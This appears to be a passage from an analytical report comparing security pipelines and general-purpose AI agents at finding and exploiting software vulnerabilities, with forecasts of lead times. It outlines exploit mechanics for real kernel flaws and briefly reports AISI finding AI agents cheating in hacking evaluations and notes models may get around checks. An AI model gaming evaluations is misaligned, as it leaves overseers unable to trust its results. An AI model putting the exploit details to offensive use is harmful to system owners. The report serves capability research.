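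The security researcher Sean Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, describes a discovery made with only a prompt. He had already found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, he used this flaw to test the model.

He first gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, enough to understand the flaw, and ran the same prompt 100 times. The model found the flaw in 8 runs. In most runs it reported that the code had no flaw, and in more than a quarter it described one that didn't exist. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

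Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, covering all the commands that ksmbd accepts, and ran the prompt another 100 times. The model found the known flaw only once, but Heelan noticed that another report described a similar flaw he had not known about.

The new flaw was in the code that logs a user off. A client can use two connections for one session, and both rely on the same record of who the user is. If the client logs off on the first connection, the kernel frees the memory holding this record, even though a request on the second may still be using it. An attacker who got other data into that memory in time might be able to take control of the kernel. The logoff code looks safe when read alone because it erases its reference to the record after freeing the memory, so finding the flaw requires thinking about what two connections might be doing at the same moment.

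Heelan also learned from the report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate, because it relied on erasing the reference in the same way. *CVE-2025-37899*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, lists the kernel developers' fixes for the new flaw.

o3 did not do all the work. Heelan chose the code, explained how ksmbd works and told the model to look for this class of flaw, called a use-after-free. He also had to recognise the correct report, and he put the ratio of true to false reports at about 1 to 50. o3 described the flaw but did not produce an input that triggered it, so no program could have picked out the report for him. This was spotting a flaw in a large extract that an expert had chosen, which is easier than searching the whole kernel.

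### The dates side by side

The table lists pipeline results and model tests by report date. The last column gives the time from each report to OpenAI's High decision.

| Date | System | Kind of system | Reported result | Months to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Team Atlanta's semifinal system | Compound pipeline | Zero-day in SQLite that causes a crash | 18 |
| 1 November 2024 | Big Sleep | Compound pipeline | Zero-day in SQLite, probably exploitable | 15 |
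| 20 November 2024 | OSS-Fuzz with model-written fuzzing harnesses | Compound pipeline | 26 new vulnerabilities | 14.5 |
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | Model in a fixed retry loop | Triggered 11 of 14 planted flaws in Nginx | about 14 |
| Early 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Minimal agent | Solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges | about 11 |
| 22 May 2025 | o3 | Prompt-only model | Zero-day in the Linux kernel | 8.5 |
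| Late June 2025 | XBOW | Compound pipeline | First place in HackerOne's US ranking | 7 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Minimal agent | Below High | 6 |
| August 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge finalists | Compound pipelines | Found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 25 real ones | 6 |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Minimal agent | Below High | 2.5 |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Minimal agent | Below High | 1.5 |
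| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Minimal agent | Treated as High | 0 |

Big Sleep's result came 15 months before OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, XBOW's came 7 months before, and the DARPA final came 6 months before. The pipelines and the model reached different milestones, so these intervals are not lead times. Big Sleep's team published no working attack, and the DARPA final required only a crash. XBOW did exploit the flaws it found, but on websites, which is roughly the skill that CVE-Bench measures. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on that test, and OpenAI still placed it below High. So none of the three pipelines had shown that it met OpenAI's definition of High before OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex might.

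A fairer milestone is finding a zero-day that could let an attacker corrupt memory in widely used software. Big Sleep's discovery became public on 1 November 2024, and o3's followed 202 days later, on 22 May 2025. That lead of just under seven months is less than half of the 15 months. XBOW's ranking and the DARPA final both came after Heelan's post, so they give the pipelines no lead on this milestone.

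Even the seven months partly reflect the wait for a better model. Big Sleep used Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Heelan published his discovery only about a month after o3 came out. The interval could also have been shorter. Sonnet 3.7 sometimes found the known flaw, so someone who ran it often enough on the right code might have made a similar discovery earlier.

Stricter milestones would change the result again. If the system has to prove that the flaw exists, Big Sleep qualifies but o3 does not, so the pipelines' lead was longer than seven months. If people may not choose the code or filter the material, Big Sleep's discovery doesn't qualify either, and the DARPA finalists have a better claim to the milestone.

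### Possible causes of the gap

OpenAI's high threshold accounts for much of the original 15 months, and the tests behind that threshold also changed. In December 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed 9 of 11 network scenarios (82%). OpenAI then added four harder scenarios, and the model failed all of them, so its score fell to 60%. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 of the 11 older scenarios, one more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so most of the difference between the two models' scores came from the new scenarios. A company with easier tests might have issued a warning in November, and one that required definitive evidence might not have issued one in February.

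The type of task also mattered. In August 2025, GPT-5 could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help, although the older o3 had found a flaw in the Linux kernel three months before. Network attacks require a long series of correct actions, while Heelan's task for o3 required careful reading. A low score on simulated attacks was therefore poor evidence about a model's ability to find flaws by reading code. The pipelines mostly looked for flaws in source code, a task at which models were already fairly strong.

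Heelan's experiment also shows that a test with too few attempts can miss an ability. o3 reported the new flaw in one of 100 runs. If that was its true success rate, a test with 16 attempts would have had about a 15% chance of recording a success. Limits on the length of each attempt can have a similar effect. Google's testers allowed 30 commands per challenge in early 2025, whereas Irregular allowed GPT-5.2-Codex 1,000 turns. Irregular's successes in vulnerability research with that model cost $5.90 each on average, while each DARPA finalist could spend up to $135,000.

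More attempts do not always help, though. In the Nginx test, Ristea and colleagues stopped at eight attempts because further tries had brought no improvement. Extra attempts also help much less without a validator, as Heelan found when he had to sort true reports from false ones by hand. Since pipelines usually include a validator, it is hard to separate the effect of spending more on attempts from the effect of scaffolding.

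Naptime is still the best evidence that the scaffold itself matters, because the same model did far better on the same tasks when it had tools. Tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max offer weaker support. OpenAI attributed much of the model's improvement to compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window (the amount of text it can process at once), and allowed it up to ten context windows. Irregular had little time to set up compaction and found the model no better than GPT-5. The model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges, and GPT-5 solved 11.

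OpenAI and Irregular used different challenges, so this comparison is imperfect. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also tried compaction on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and saw no significant benefit, though it was not testing hacking. If compaction did help, developers should test models in a good scaffold, but it need not be a security pipeline, because compaction is a general-purpose feature.

Human help made some early results possible but cannot explain all of them. People narrowed the search for both Big Sleep and o3, but the DARPA finalists worked without human help, although the organisers had supplied the fuzzing harnesses. In OpenAI's own tests, earlier models could complete the scenario with the modified server once they had a small hint, the memory addresses. A forecaster who counts results obtained with that hint would therefore date the ability to an earlier model rather than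 to GPT-5.3-Codex.

Selective publication is the hardest cause to measure. Developers reported the tests that their models failed, but Google and XBOW did not reveal how often their pipelines had searched without success. The DARPA final is an exception because the organisers recorded every system's results. Heelan also reported his false alarms, but nobody knows how many other people had run models over kernel code by then and either found nothing or kept their findings private. The first discovery by a model without tools may have come before May 2025, and the success rate of people who tried may be much lower than his account suggests.

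## General-purpose agents in 2026 and the dispute over model or system

In early February 2026, the same week that OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, without a security-specific scaffold, more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could also turn many flaws into working attacks. The security company AISLE replied that the system around a model matters more than the model. Tests from 2026 support each side on different tasks. Better models were far better at building attacks, but adding a pipeline still helped a given model find more new flaws.

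### More than 500 flaws without a special scaffold

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that held the latest versions of open-source projects. The machine had ordinary utilities such as Python, and debuggers and fuzzers. The researchers did not tell the model how to use these tools or give it a method for finding flaws.

Anthropic looked mainly for memory corruption, because a crash or a sanitizer's report can confirm it. The model then critically reviewed the crashes it had found, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by importance. Anthropic's researchers validated the flaws before the company reported them, and outside experts joined them as the number of flaws grew.

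Opus 4.6 largely decided for itself how to search for vulnerabilities in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. It first tried fuzzing and then read through the code, but found nothing either way. It then turned to the project's history, found a security-related commit, and looked for other places that called the same function and might still need the fix. It found one and wrote a file that crashed the program. Opus 4.6 used this method, called variant analysis, without being told to, whereas Google's engineers had chosen it for Big Sleep in 2024.

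Another flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images, whose programmers had assumed that compressed data is always smaller than the original. Opus 4.6 worked out that GIF's compression method inserts an extra marker when its table of symbols fills up, and could therefore construct an image that grew when compressed and overflowed a buffer. A fuzzer could run every line and branch of CGIF without exposing this flaw, because triggering it requires a very specific sequence of operations.

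A minimal agent did the search, but Anthropic chose the projects, installed the security tools, and paid people to remove the errors that the automatic checks had missed. Carlini and colleagues do not report the number of runs, the cost, or how many reports reviewers rejected, so the total of 500 is little help in estimating how often the model succeeded.

General-purpose agents had also found zero-days before Opus 4.6. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran such agents on 431 open-source projects and found 25 previously unknown flaws. They found others when agents trying to reproduce old flaws accidentally triggered new ones. Opus 4.6 differed mainly in the number and severity of its discoveries.

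### From crashes to working attacks

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that is nearly as simple. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. The scaffold then starts an isolated copy of the program with its source code and runs Claude Code with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. Each agent gets a different file, starting with the highest rated. Finally, another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

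This setup is slightly more than a minimal agent, because the ranking and the final review are specific to security work. But each agent still decides how to examine its file.

A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived. OpenBSD compares the pieces' numbers by subtracting one from another, which gives the wrong result when the numbers are about two billion apart. An attacker can therefore send a number that OpenBSD treats as both below one limit and above a higher one. The system then deletes the only entry in a list, tries to add to the empty list, and crashes. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

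In FreeBSD, a related operating system, Mythos Preview found a flaw and also built an attack that exploits it. The faulty code copies data from the network into a buffer with 96 bytes of free space. It checks the length against a limit of 400 bytes, so an attacker can write up to 304 bytes too many. The attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions but had room for only 200, so the model split it across six network requests, the first five of which stored pieces in memory for the last to use. The attack gives a stranger on the internet complete control of the server. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

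Anthropic ran both models on several of the same tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these tests, both academic benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and ExploitGym contains 898 known flaws in a wider range of software.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Minor crashes in about 7,000 runs on open-source projects | about 250–275 | 595 |
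| Complete control of a program in the same runs | 0 | 10 |
| Working attacks on known flaws in Firefox | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitBench: flaws that let the model run its own code | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: working attacks through the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |

Each test used much the same setup for both models, so the model accounts for most of the difference. The gain was far larger in building attacks than in finding and proving flaws. Working attacks rose at least tenfold on every test, while minor crashes a little more than doubled.

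ExploitBench also provides slight evidence that scaffolding can help with attacks. The only other model on its scoreboard to run its own code did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, and it used a proprietary scaffold.

After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network but had not managed to exploit any of them. Its only successful attacks required an existing account on the machine, and they usually combined two to four flaws.

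Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could not check most of them in April, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% and Anthropic was withholding the details. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and given 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview independently. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 also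 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so these results do not show that it could break into a well-defended company. But they may understate its ability in another respect, because performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. On its shorter tasks, AISI used a simple scaffold and a cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and it acknowledges that these choices lower the scores.

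AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had improved faster than its earlier trend predicted. The Frontier Model Forum argues instead that models' ability to find real flaws on their own was on trend, and it traces that trend to the SQLite flaw from DARPA's 2024 competition. But a compound pipeline found that flaw, so the trend starts with a pipeline and ends with a model in a simple loop. Because it mixes two forecasting units, it cannot show how quickly either improved.

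### AISLE's case for the system

AISLE sells a pipeline that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Days after the Mythos announcement, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that a company's lasting advantage in this field comes from its system, "not the model".

Fort gave eight small or cheap models the faulty FreeBSD function, explained where its data came from, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model got a single prompt and no tools. All eight found the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

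A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of these models the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the test with more models and published the results. The table shows these results beside the grades he gave the models for explaining the OpenBSD flaw.

| Model | Called the repaired FreeBSD code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
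| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F |

In 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code, the models reported a flaw that was no longer there. A model that calls both versions vulnerable may be flagging any function that copies data from a network, so the success of all eight models on the original function is weak evidence that they recognised the actual mistake. Only GPT-OSS-120b got both versions right every time, and it also fully explained the much subtler OpenBSD flaw. Its results in Fort's tests show that a cheap model can recognise a difficult flaw when given the right code.

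Fort replied that false alarms are the reason a model needs a system around it. He argues that a pipeline can use cheap models to scan everything and then filter out their mistakes. For memory errors, the pipeline can filter out reports by checking whether the program crashes, but a model first has to write the input that causes the crash. Fort did not test whether the small models could write such inputs.

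The other main objection is that Fort had already done the search. Mythos Preview had hundreds of files to choose from, while the small models received one function. Fort accepts that this makes his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a full scan. He answers that any good pipeline narrows the search in the same way, as Anthropic's did when it ranked files. This is a fair point about Anthropic's scaffold, but ranking only picks out files that deserve attention. An agent must still find the faulty function, and most of the files will contain no serious flaw.

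The small models also did not build any attacks. Fort told them which of FreeBSD's defences were missing and asked how they would exploit the flaw. They gave plausible outlines, but none of these spread the attack over several requests, and nobody ran the models' code. Fort agrees that Mythos Preview is distinctly more capable at building attacks, but says that defenders rarely need a complete one.

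AISLE has better evidence in its pipeline's record. Fort reports more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects since mid-2025, including 15 in OpenSSL. Those 15 include all 12 flaws fixed in a single OpenSSL release. AISLE used models from several developers, and Anthropic's did not consistently do best. Maintainers accepted these reports, so AISLE's commercial interest is little reason to doubt the discoveries. But the record covers only the pipeline, so it does not show how many of the same flaws a minimal agent would have found with the same models.

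The two companies were partly talking about different tasks. Fort is largely right that Mythos Preview was not needed to spot a flaw in code the model is shown. AISLE's record shows that a pipeline could find flaws in large codebases without Mythos Preview, but it does not show that the pipeline was better than a minimal agent. It is harder to judge whether Mythos Preview was needed to prove a flaw, because Fort's models could not run code. The evidence favours Anthropic on building attacks, because replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview raised the number of successes from a handful to well over a hundred with no comparable change in the scaffold.

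### One benchmark, three scores

Microsoft made a similar case for the system in May 2026, when it announced a pipeline called MDASH. Some of its builders came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's competition. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), MDASH has more than 100 specialised agents that use several models. It indexes the code and studies past commits, then one group of agents lists suspected flaws. Other agents argue for and against each suspicion. MDASH merges duplicates and, where possible, writes and runs an input that triggers the flaw.

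MDASH helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. Microsoft also ran it on old versions of two Windows components, where it found 96% of 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other. The 96% result depended partly on an add-on that engineers had written to construct log files in that component's format. A general-purpose model would have had to work out the format itself.

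Microsoft explains at length why single-model systems missed two of the Windows flaws, but it reports no test of one. It bases its comparison with other systems on CyberGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 projects. In the standard setting, an agent receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, often with its approximate location. The agent must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. This setting mainly tests whether the agent can prove a flaw, because the description removes much of the need to search for it. In a harder setting, the agent gets no description.

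GPT-5 with reasoning switched on had the best result in the original tests, 22.0%. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026 and argues that the standard setting has become too easy. In May, MDASH scored 88.45% using models already on general sale. Three weeks later, Microsoft (2026) reported 96.55%.

Much of this apparent lead depends on the scoring rule. In August, *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) gave three scores for the latest version of the pipeline. It scored 96% if any crash counted, including one from a different flaw. It scored 90.4% if at least one of its inputs had to trigger the intended flaw, and 86.3% if it had to choose a single input to submit. Microsoft's chart shows four competing models scoring between 83.2% and 85.6% but doesn't show which rule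 was used for them. If it was the strictest rule, MDASH led the best of them by 0.7 percentage points.

MDASH still offers some support for the argument about cheap models. Microsoft designed a small security model to handle up to 90% of the pipeline's tasks and left the hardest to GPT-5.4. The combination scored about as well as the version Microsoft reported in June and cost half as much as MDASH's best previous set of models. Microsoft sells MDASH and did not test GPT-5.4 alone under the same rules, so we cannot tell from its figures how much the pipeline added.

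XBOW's tests have the opposite limitation, because they keep the pipeline fixed and change the model. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 and did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it. Ford concludes that a model alone is never enough, but the measurements show only that the choice of model matters a great deal inside XBOW's pipeline.

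### The same models with and without a pipeline

Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *CODE-AUGUR*. They tested three systems with the same two models: Claude Code as a minimal agent, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, and their own pipeline, Code-Augur. Each system received a fuzzing harness and had four hours, 12 processor cores and up to $100 of model use per challenge. A flaw counted only if the system produced an input that triggered it.

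Code-Augur addresses a weakness of ordinary agents, which test the code they suspect but not the code they have judged safe. When Code-Augur's model judges code safe, it must write its reason into the program as a check, which a fuzzer then tries to break. In gpsd, a program that reads GPS receivers, the model assumed that the number of visible satellites would never exceed 184, the size of an array. The fuzzer broke the check with a packet that gave a higher number. When a check fails, the model works out whether the code has a real flaw or the assumption was merely wrong.

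The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6. "Planted" flaws come from DARPA's competition, and "recent" flaws are ones that other people reported between February and April 2026. "New" flaws are any others that the systems found in the same programs.

| System | Planted flaws (of 39) | New flaws in those programs | Recent flaws (of 24) | New flaws in those programs | Average cost per audit |
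|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur | 33 | 26 | 8 | 50 | $45.41 |
| Claude Code | 32 | 12 | 10 | 26 | $16.04 |
| Atlantis | 25 | 11 | 9 (of 22) | 20 | $73.90 |

The minimal agent did as well as the new pipeline on known flaws and clearly better than the competition's winner on planted ones. This shows that by 2026 a general-purpose agent could find and prove most of these flaws on a modest budget, with no workflow designed for the job. It does not mean that Claude Code would have won the competition, because Atlantis was designed for far more than 12 cores, and an ensemble of fuzzers loses more performance than a coding agent when computing power is short.

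Code-Augur kept a large advantage on new flaws, finding 76 to Claude Code's 38, but the size of this advantage depends heavily on gpsd. Across four versions of that program, Code-Augur found 37 new flaws and Claude Code found none, though some of the 37 may be the same flaw in different versions. Among the other programs with recent flaws, Claude Code found 26 new ones and Code-Augur 13, mostly because Claude Code did very well on one library for 3D models. Code-Augur found new flaws in more of the programs, so its advantage is probably real, but it could be much smaller than two to one.

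Cost also matters. A Code-Augur audit cost nearly three times as much as a Claude Code audit, and Luo and colleagues did not test how many more flaws Claude Code would find in three runs. On XBOW's public tasks, a second pass put Codex ahead of a pipeline.

The pipeline mattered most when the model was cheap. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, Code-Augur found 100 flaws in total at about $2 per audit, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 80 at $16 per audit. This supports Fort's claim that a good system can make up for a weaker model, at least for finding and proving flaws. Code-Augur still did better with Sonnet, and Luo and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek had difficulty sustaining the long task of writing and revising checks.

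The pipeline's advantage has therefore shrunk most on tasks with a known answer, such as reproducing a flaw or breaking into a practice website. It has persisted in the search for new flaws, where a system has to cover a lot of code and check its own findings. No published test shows a comparable advantage in building attacks, where the largest known improvement came from a new model.

### Models that build their own pipelines

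These comparisons become harder to interpret as models take over the engineers' work. Opus 4.6 chose its own sequence of methods when it tried fuzzing Ghostscript, gave up and searched the commit history. The table shows who made the main decisions in four systems.

| System | Who decided where to look | Who chose the method | What confirmed a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (2024) | People filtered recent commits | People chose variant analysis, and the model chose the steps | A crash, then human review |
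| Opus 4.6 | People chose the project, and the model chose the code | The model | A crash, then review by the model and by people |
| Mythos Preview | People chose the project, and the model ranked its files | The model | A crash or a working attack, then review by the model and by people |
| MDASH | A fixed stage mapped the code and its likely points of attack | People assigned roles to more than 100 agents | Debate between agents and, where possible, a crash |

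A minimal agent makes its own plan, even when it writes fuzzing harnesses and runs a fuzzer, while MDASH follows a plan that engineers wrote. This difference matters for a forecast because an attacker must build or buy a pipeline, but an attacker who has the model already has its ability to plan.

Developers can also copy useful practices from a model into a pipeline, or train a model to follow those of a pipeline. Claude Code had a shell, so it could have written checks for its assumptions and run a fuzzer on them, but Code-Augur makes the model do this every time. Of the flaws that Code-Augur found with Sonnet, 36% to 41% came from these checks, and most of the others came from just reading the code, which an ordinary agent also does. If a later model made such checks without prompting, much of Code-Augur's advantage might disappear.

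Validators are harder to replace with the model itself, because their value comes from being independent of it. After the model had reviewed its own reports, Anthropic still relied on sanitizers and then on people to check them. A more capable model may also be better at getting around a check. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A test of an agent that runs its own tools therefore needs a check that the agent cannot alter.

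### Summer and autumn 2026

Software makers published many more serious vulnerabilities after the Mythos announcement. The research group Epoch AI counted about 1,550 high- or critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly three times the previous monthly record, and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times that record. Anthropic and OpenAI had started programmes to help defenders find flaws, which probably explains part of the increase. The totals don't separate flaws found by pipelines from those found by minimal agents, fuzzers or people.

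Newer benchmarks give agents less help. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) describes CyberGym-E2E, from the team behind CyberGym, as a test of whether agents can handle a vulnerability's full lifecycle. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and repair security bugs. A model called Wonder led it on 5 November with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with about 78% each. GPT-6 Sol took about 12 minutes and cost about $1.34 per test.

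Open models, which anyone can download, also gain such abilities fairly quickly. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap it had measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. Anyone can put an open model into a pipeline such as Code-Augur, so the strongest system available to an attacker may be better than tests of the open model alone suggest.

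## How to turn a pipeline's advantage into months of lead

With the same model, Code-Augur found twice as many new flaws as Claude Code. How soon a newer model could find as many without the pipeline depends on how much the pipeline adds and how fast models improve. If a pipeline doubles a model's ability, and models alone double in ability every six months, the pipeline is six months ahead. Both numbers vary in practice, and published measurements imply leads from zero to several years. The longest leads come mostly from comparing a strong system with a poorly equipped one.

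### The simplest model

The calculation needs a scale on which ability can double, and a common choice is METR's time horizon. Testers record how long people take on a range of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon solves about half of the tasks that take a person an hour.

Suppose a bare model has a horizon of A today, and that newer models double it every d months. After t months the horizon is A × 2^(t/d). A pipeline multiplies this by a constant g. The two kinds of system then reach a horizon of L at these times:

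- Bare model: t = d × log2(L / A)
- Pipeline: t = d × log2(L / (g × A))

The difference is the lead time:

lead = d × log2(g)

The pipeline's advantage equals log2(g) doublings. A and L cancel out, so the lead is the same at every level of ability.

If d = 6 months and the bare model has a horizon of one hour, a pipeline with g = 2 can handle two-hour tasks today, and the bare model will need one doubling, or 6 months, to do the same. With g = 4, the pipeline can handle four-hour tasks and is two doublings, or 12 months, ahead. Each further doubling of g adds another 6 months, so a pipeline that multiplied the horizon by 16 would be only two years ahead.

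Most benchmarks report a success rate, which can't keep doubling because it stops at 100%. A better scale is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. On this scale, going from 89% to 99% is about six times as large a step as going from 50% to 60%. If bare models gain m log-odds a month, the pipeline's lead in months is the difference in log-odds between the pipeline and the bare model, divided by m.

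For example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on the memory corruption tests with twenty plain answers and 0.55 with twenty Naptime runs. The log-odds are −0.75 and 0.20, a difference of 0.95. Assuming the log-odds rise by 0.1 a month, the lead is 9.5 months. Nobody measured the trend on those tests, and at 0.2 a month the lead would be less than five months.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. On the buffer overflow tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02 without Naptime and 0.99 with it. That is a difference of 8.5 log-odds, or seven years of lead under the same assumed trend. GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the formula gives no finite lead. When one system fails almost every task and the other passes almost every task, the test can show that the gain is large but can't measure how large it is.

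### How fast models improve at hacking

Estimates of d for hacking tasks range from under five months to nearly ten. A June 2025 analysis of five benchmarks, described in Peters (2025), *extending cyber task horizons*, found a doubling time of about five months. A 2026 study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which involved ten professional security experts, found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). AISI estimated 8 months from its own tasks in November 2025 and lowered this to 4.7 months in February 2026.

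| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Lead if g = 2 | Lead if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, June 2025 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| AISI's tasks, November 2025 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| AISI's tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Lyptus Research, trend since 2019 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Lyptus Research, trend since 2024 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.4 |

AISI's revision alone cuts the lead of a pipeline with g = 4 from 16 months to 9.4. The lead depends on the value of d after the pipeline reaches a milestone, because that is when bare models are catching up. A forecaster who relies on a long historical average will therefore overestimate the lead if progress has sped up.

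AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out of the data. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend, so progress may have sped up again since then. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and both models solved nearly all six.

The values of g and d must also come from the same scale. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, used a hacking competition in March 2025 to estimate a horizon of about one hour. Peters put the best models of June 2025 at six minutes. At a doubling time of five months, a tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or 17 months, yet the two estimates are only three months apart and the higher one came first. The competition's agents came from teams trying to win, whereas Peters's evaluations gave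 models one attempt at each task. Petrov and Volkov also timed the median competitor who solved each challenge, who may be slower than the people Peters's estimate relies on.

Code-Augur's result has the same problem, because twice as many flaws does not mean twice the time horizon. On Anthropic's tests, the number of minor crashes more than doubled in about two months, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If the count of new flaws rose as quickly, a pipeline that doubled that count would be only about two months ahead.

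### Gains measured as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses one scale to compare techniques applied after a model's main training, such as tools, better prompts, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. The scale, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C does as well with the technique as a model trained with 5C does without it, the gain is 5.

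One of their examples is LATS, a scaffold that lets a model explore many possible solutions, test them and learn from the failures. On a programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4 probably took about 10 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 10. However, LATS used about 80 times as much compute to solve each problem. Most of the techniques they studied had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

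The compute-equivalent gain can replace g in the first formula, with d as the doubling time of training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a gain of 5 gives a lead of 21 months, and a gain of 20 gives 39 months. These figures are too high because models also improve through better algorithms. If algorithms contribute as much as compute, the leads halve to about 10 and 19 months.

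Davidson and colleagues examined no techniques specific to security, and they took their data from papers whose authors had a reason to choose flattering benchmarks. Their survey is more useful as evidence of how much a gain can vary. Toolformer, a model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translator, gained more than twentyfold on arithmetic and factual questions but did not improve significantly at translation. For many scaffolds, the researchers could not calculate a gain, because a model without tools cannot do the task however much compute goes into its training. A prompt-only model, for instance, can never run a program to confirm a crash. The pipeline's lead on that task lasts until someone gives the model a shell, regardless of how fast models improve.

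### Forecasts with low and high elicitation

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast how well agents would do on several benchmarks, once with a simple scaffold and once with the best published scaffolds. One benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions.

They first fit a straight line to the ratings of leading models over time, taken from a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then fit an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. On such a curve, the log-odds of success rise linearly with the rating, and therefore with time. The forecast thus rests on the same assumption as the formula for success rates, and it implies a value for the monthly trend.

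For the low-elicitation forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in a minimal agent that had a shell, Python and a file editor and was limited to 50 messages per run. The high-elicitation forecast adds the best scores from public leaderboards. The table compares Cybench with SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Reaches 90%, low | Reaches 90%, high | Lead at 90% |
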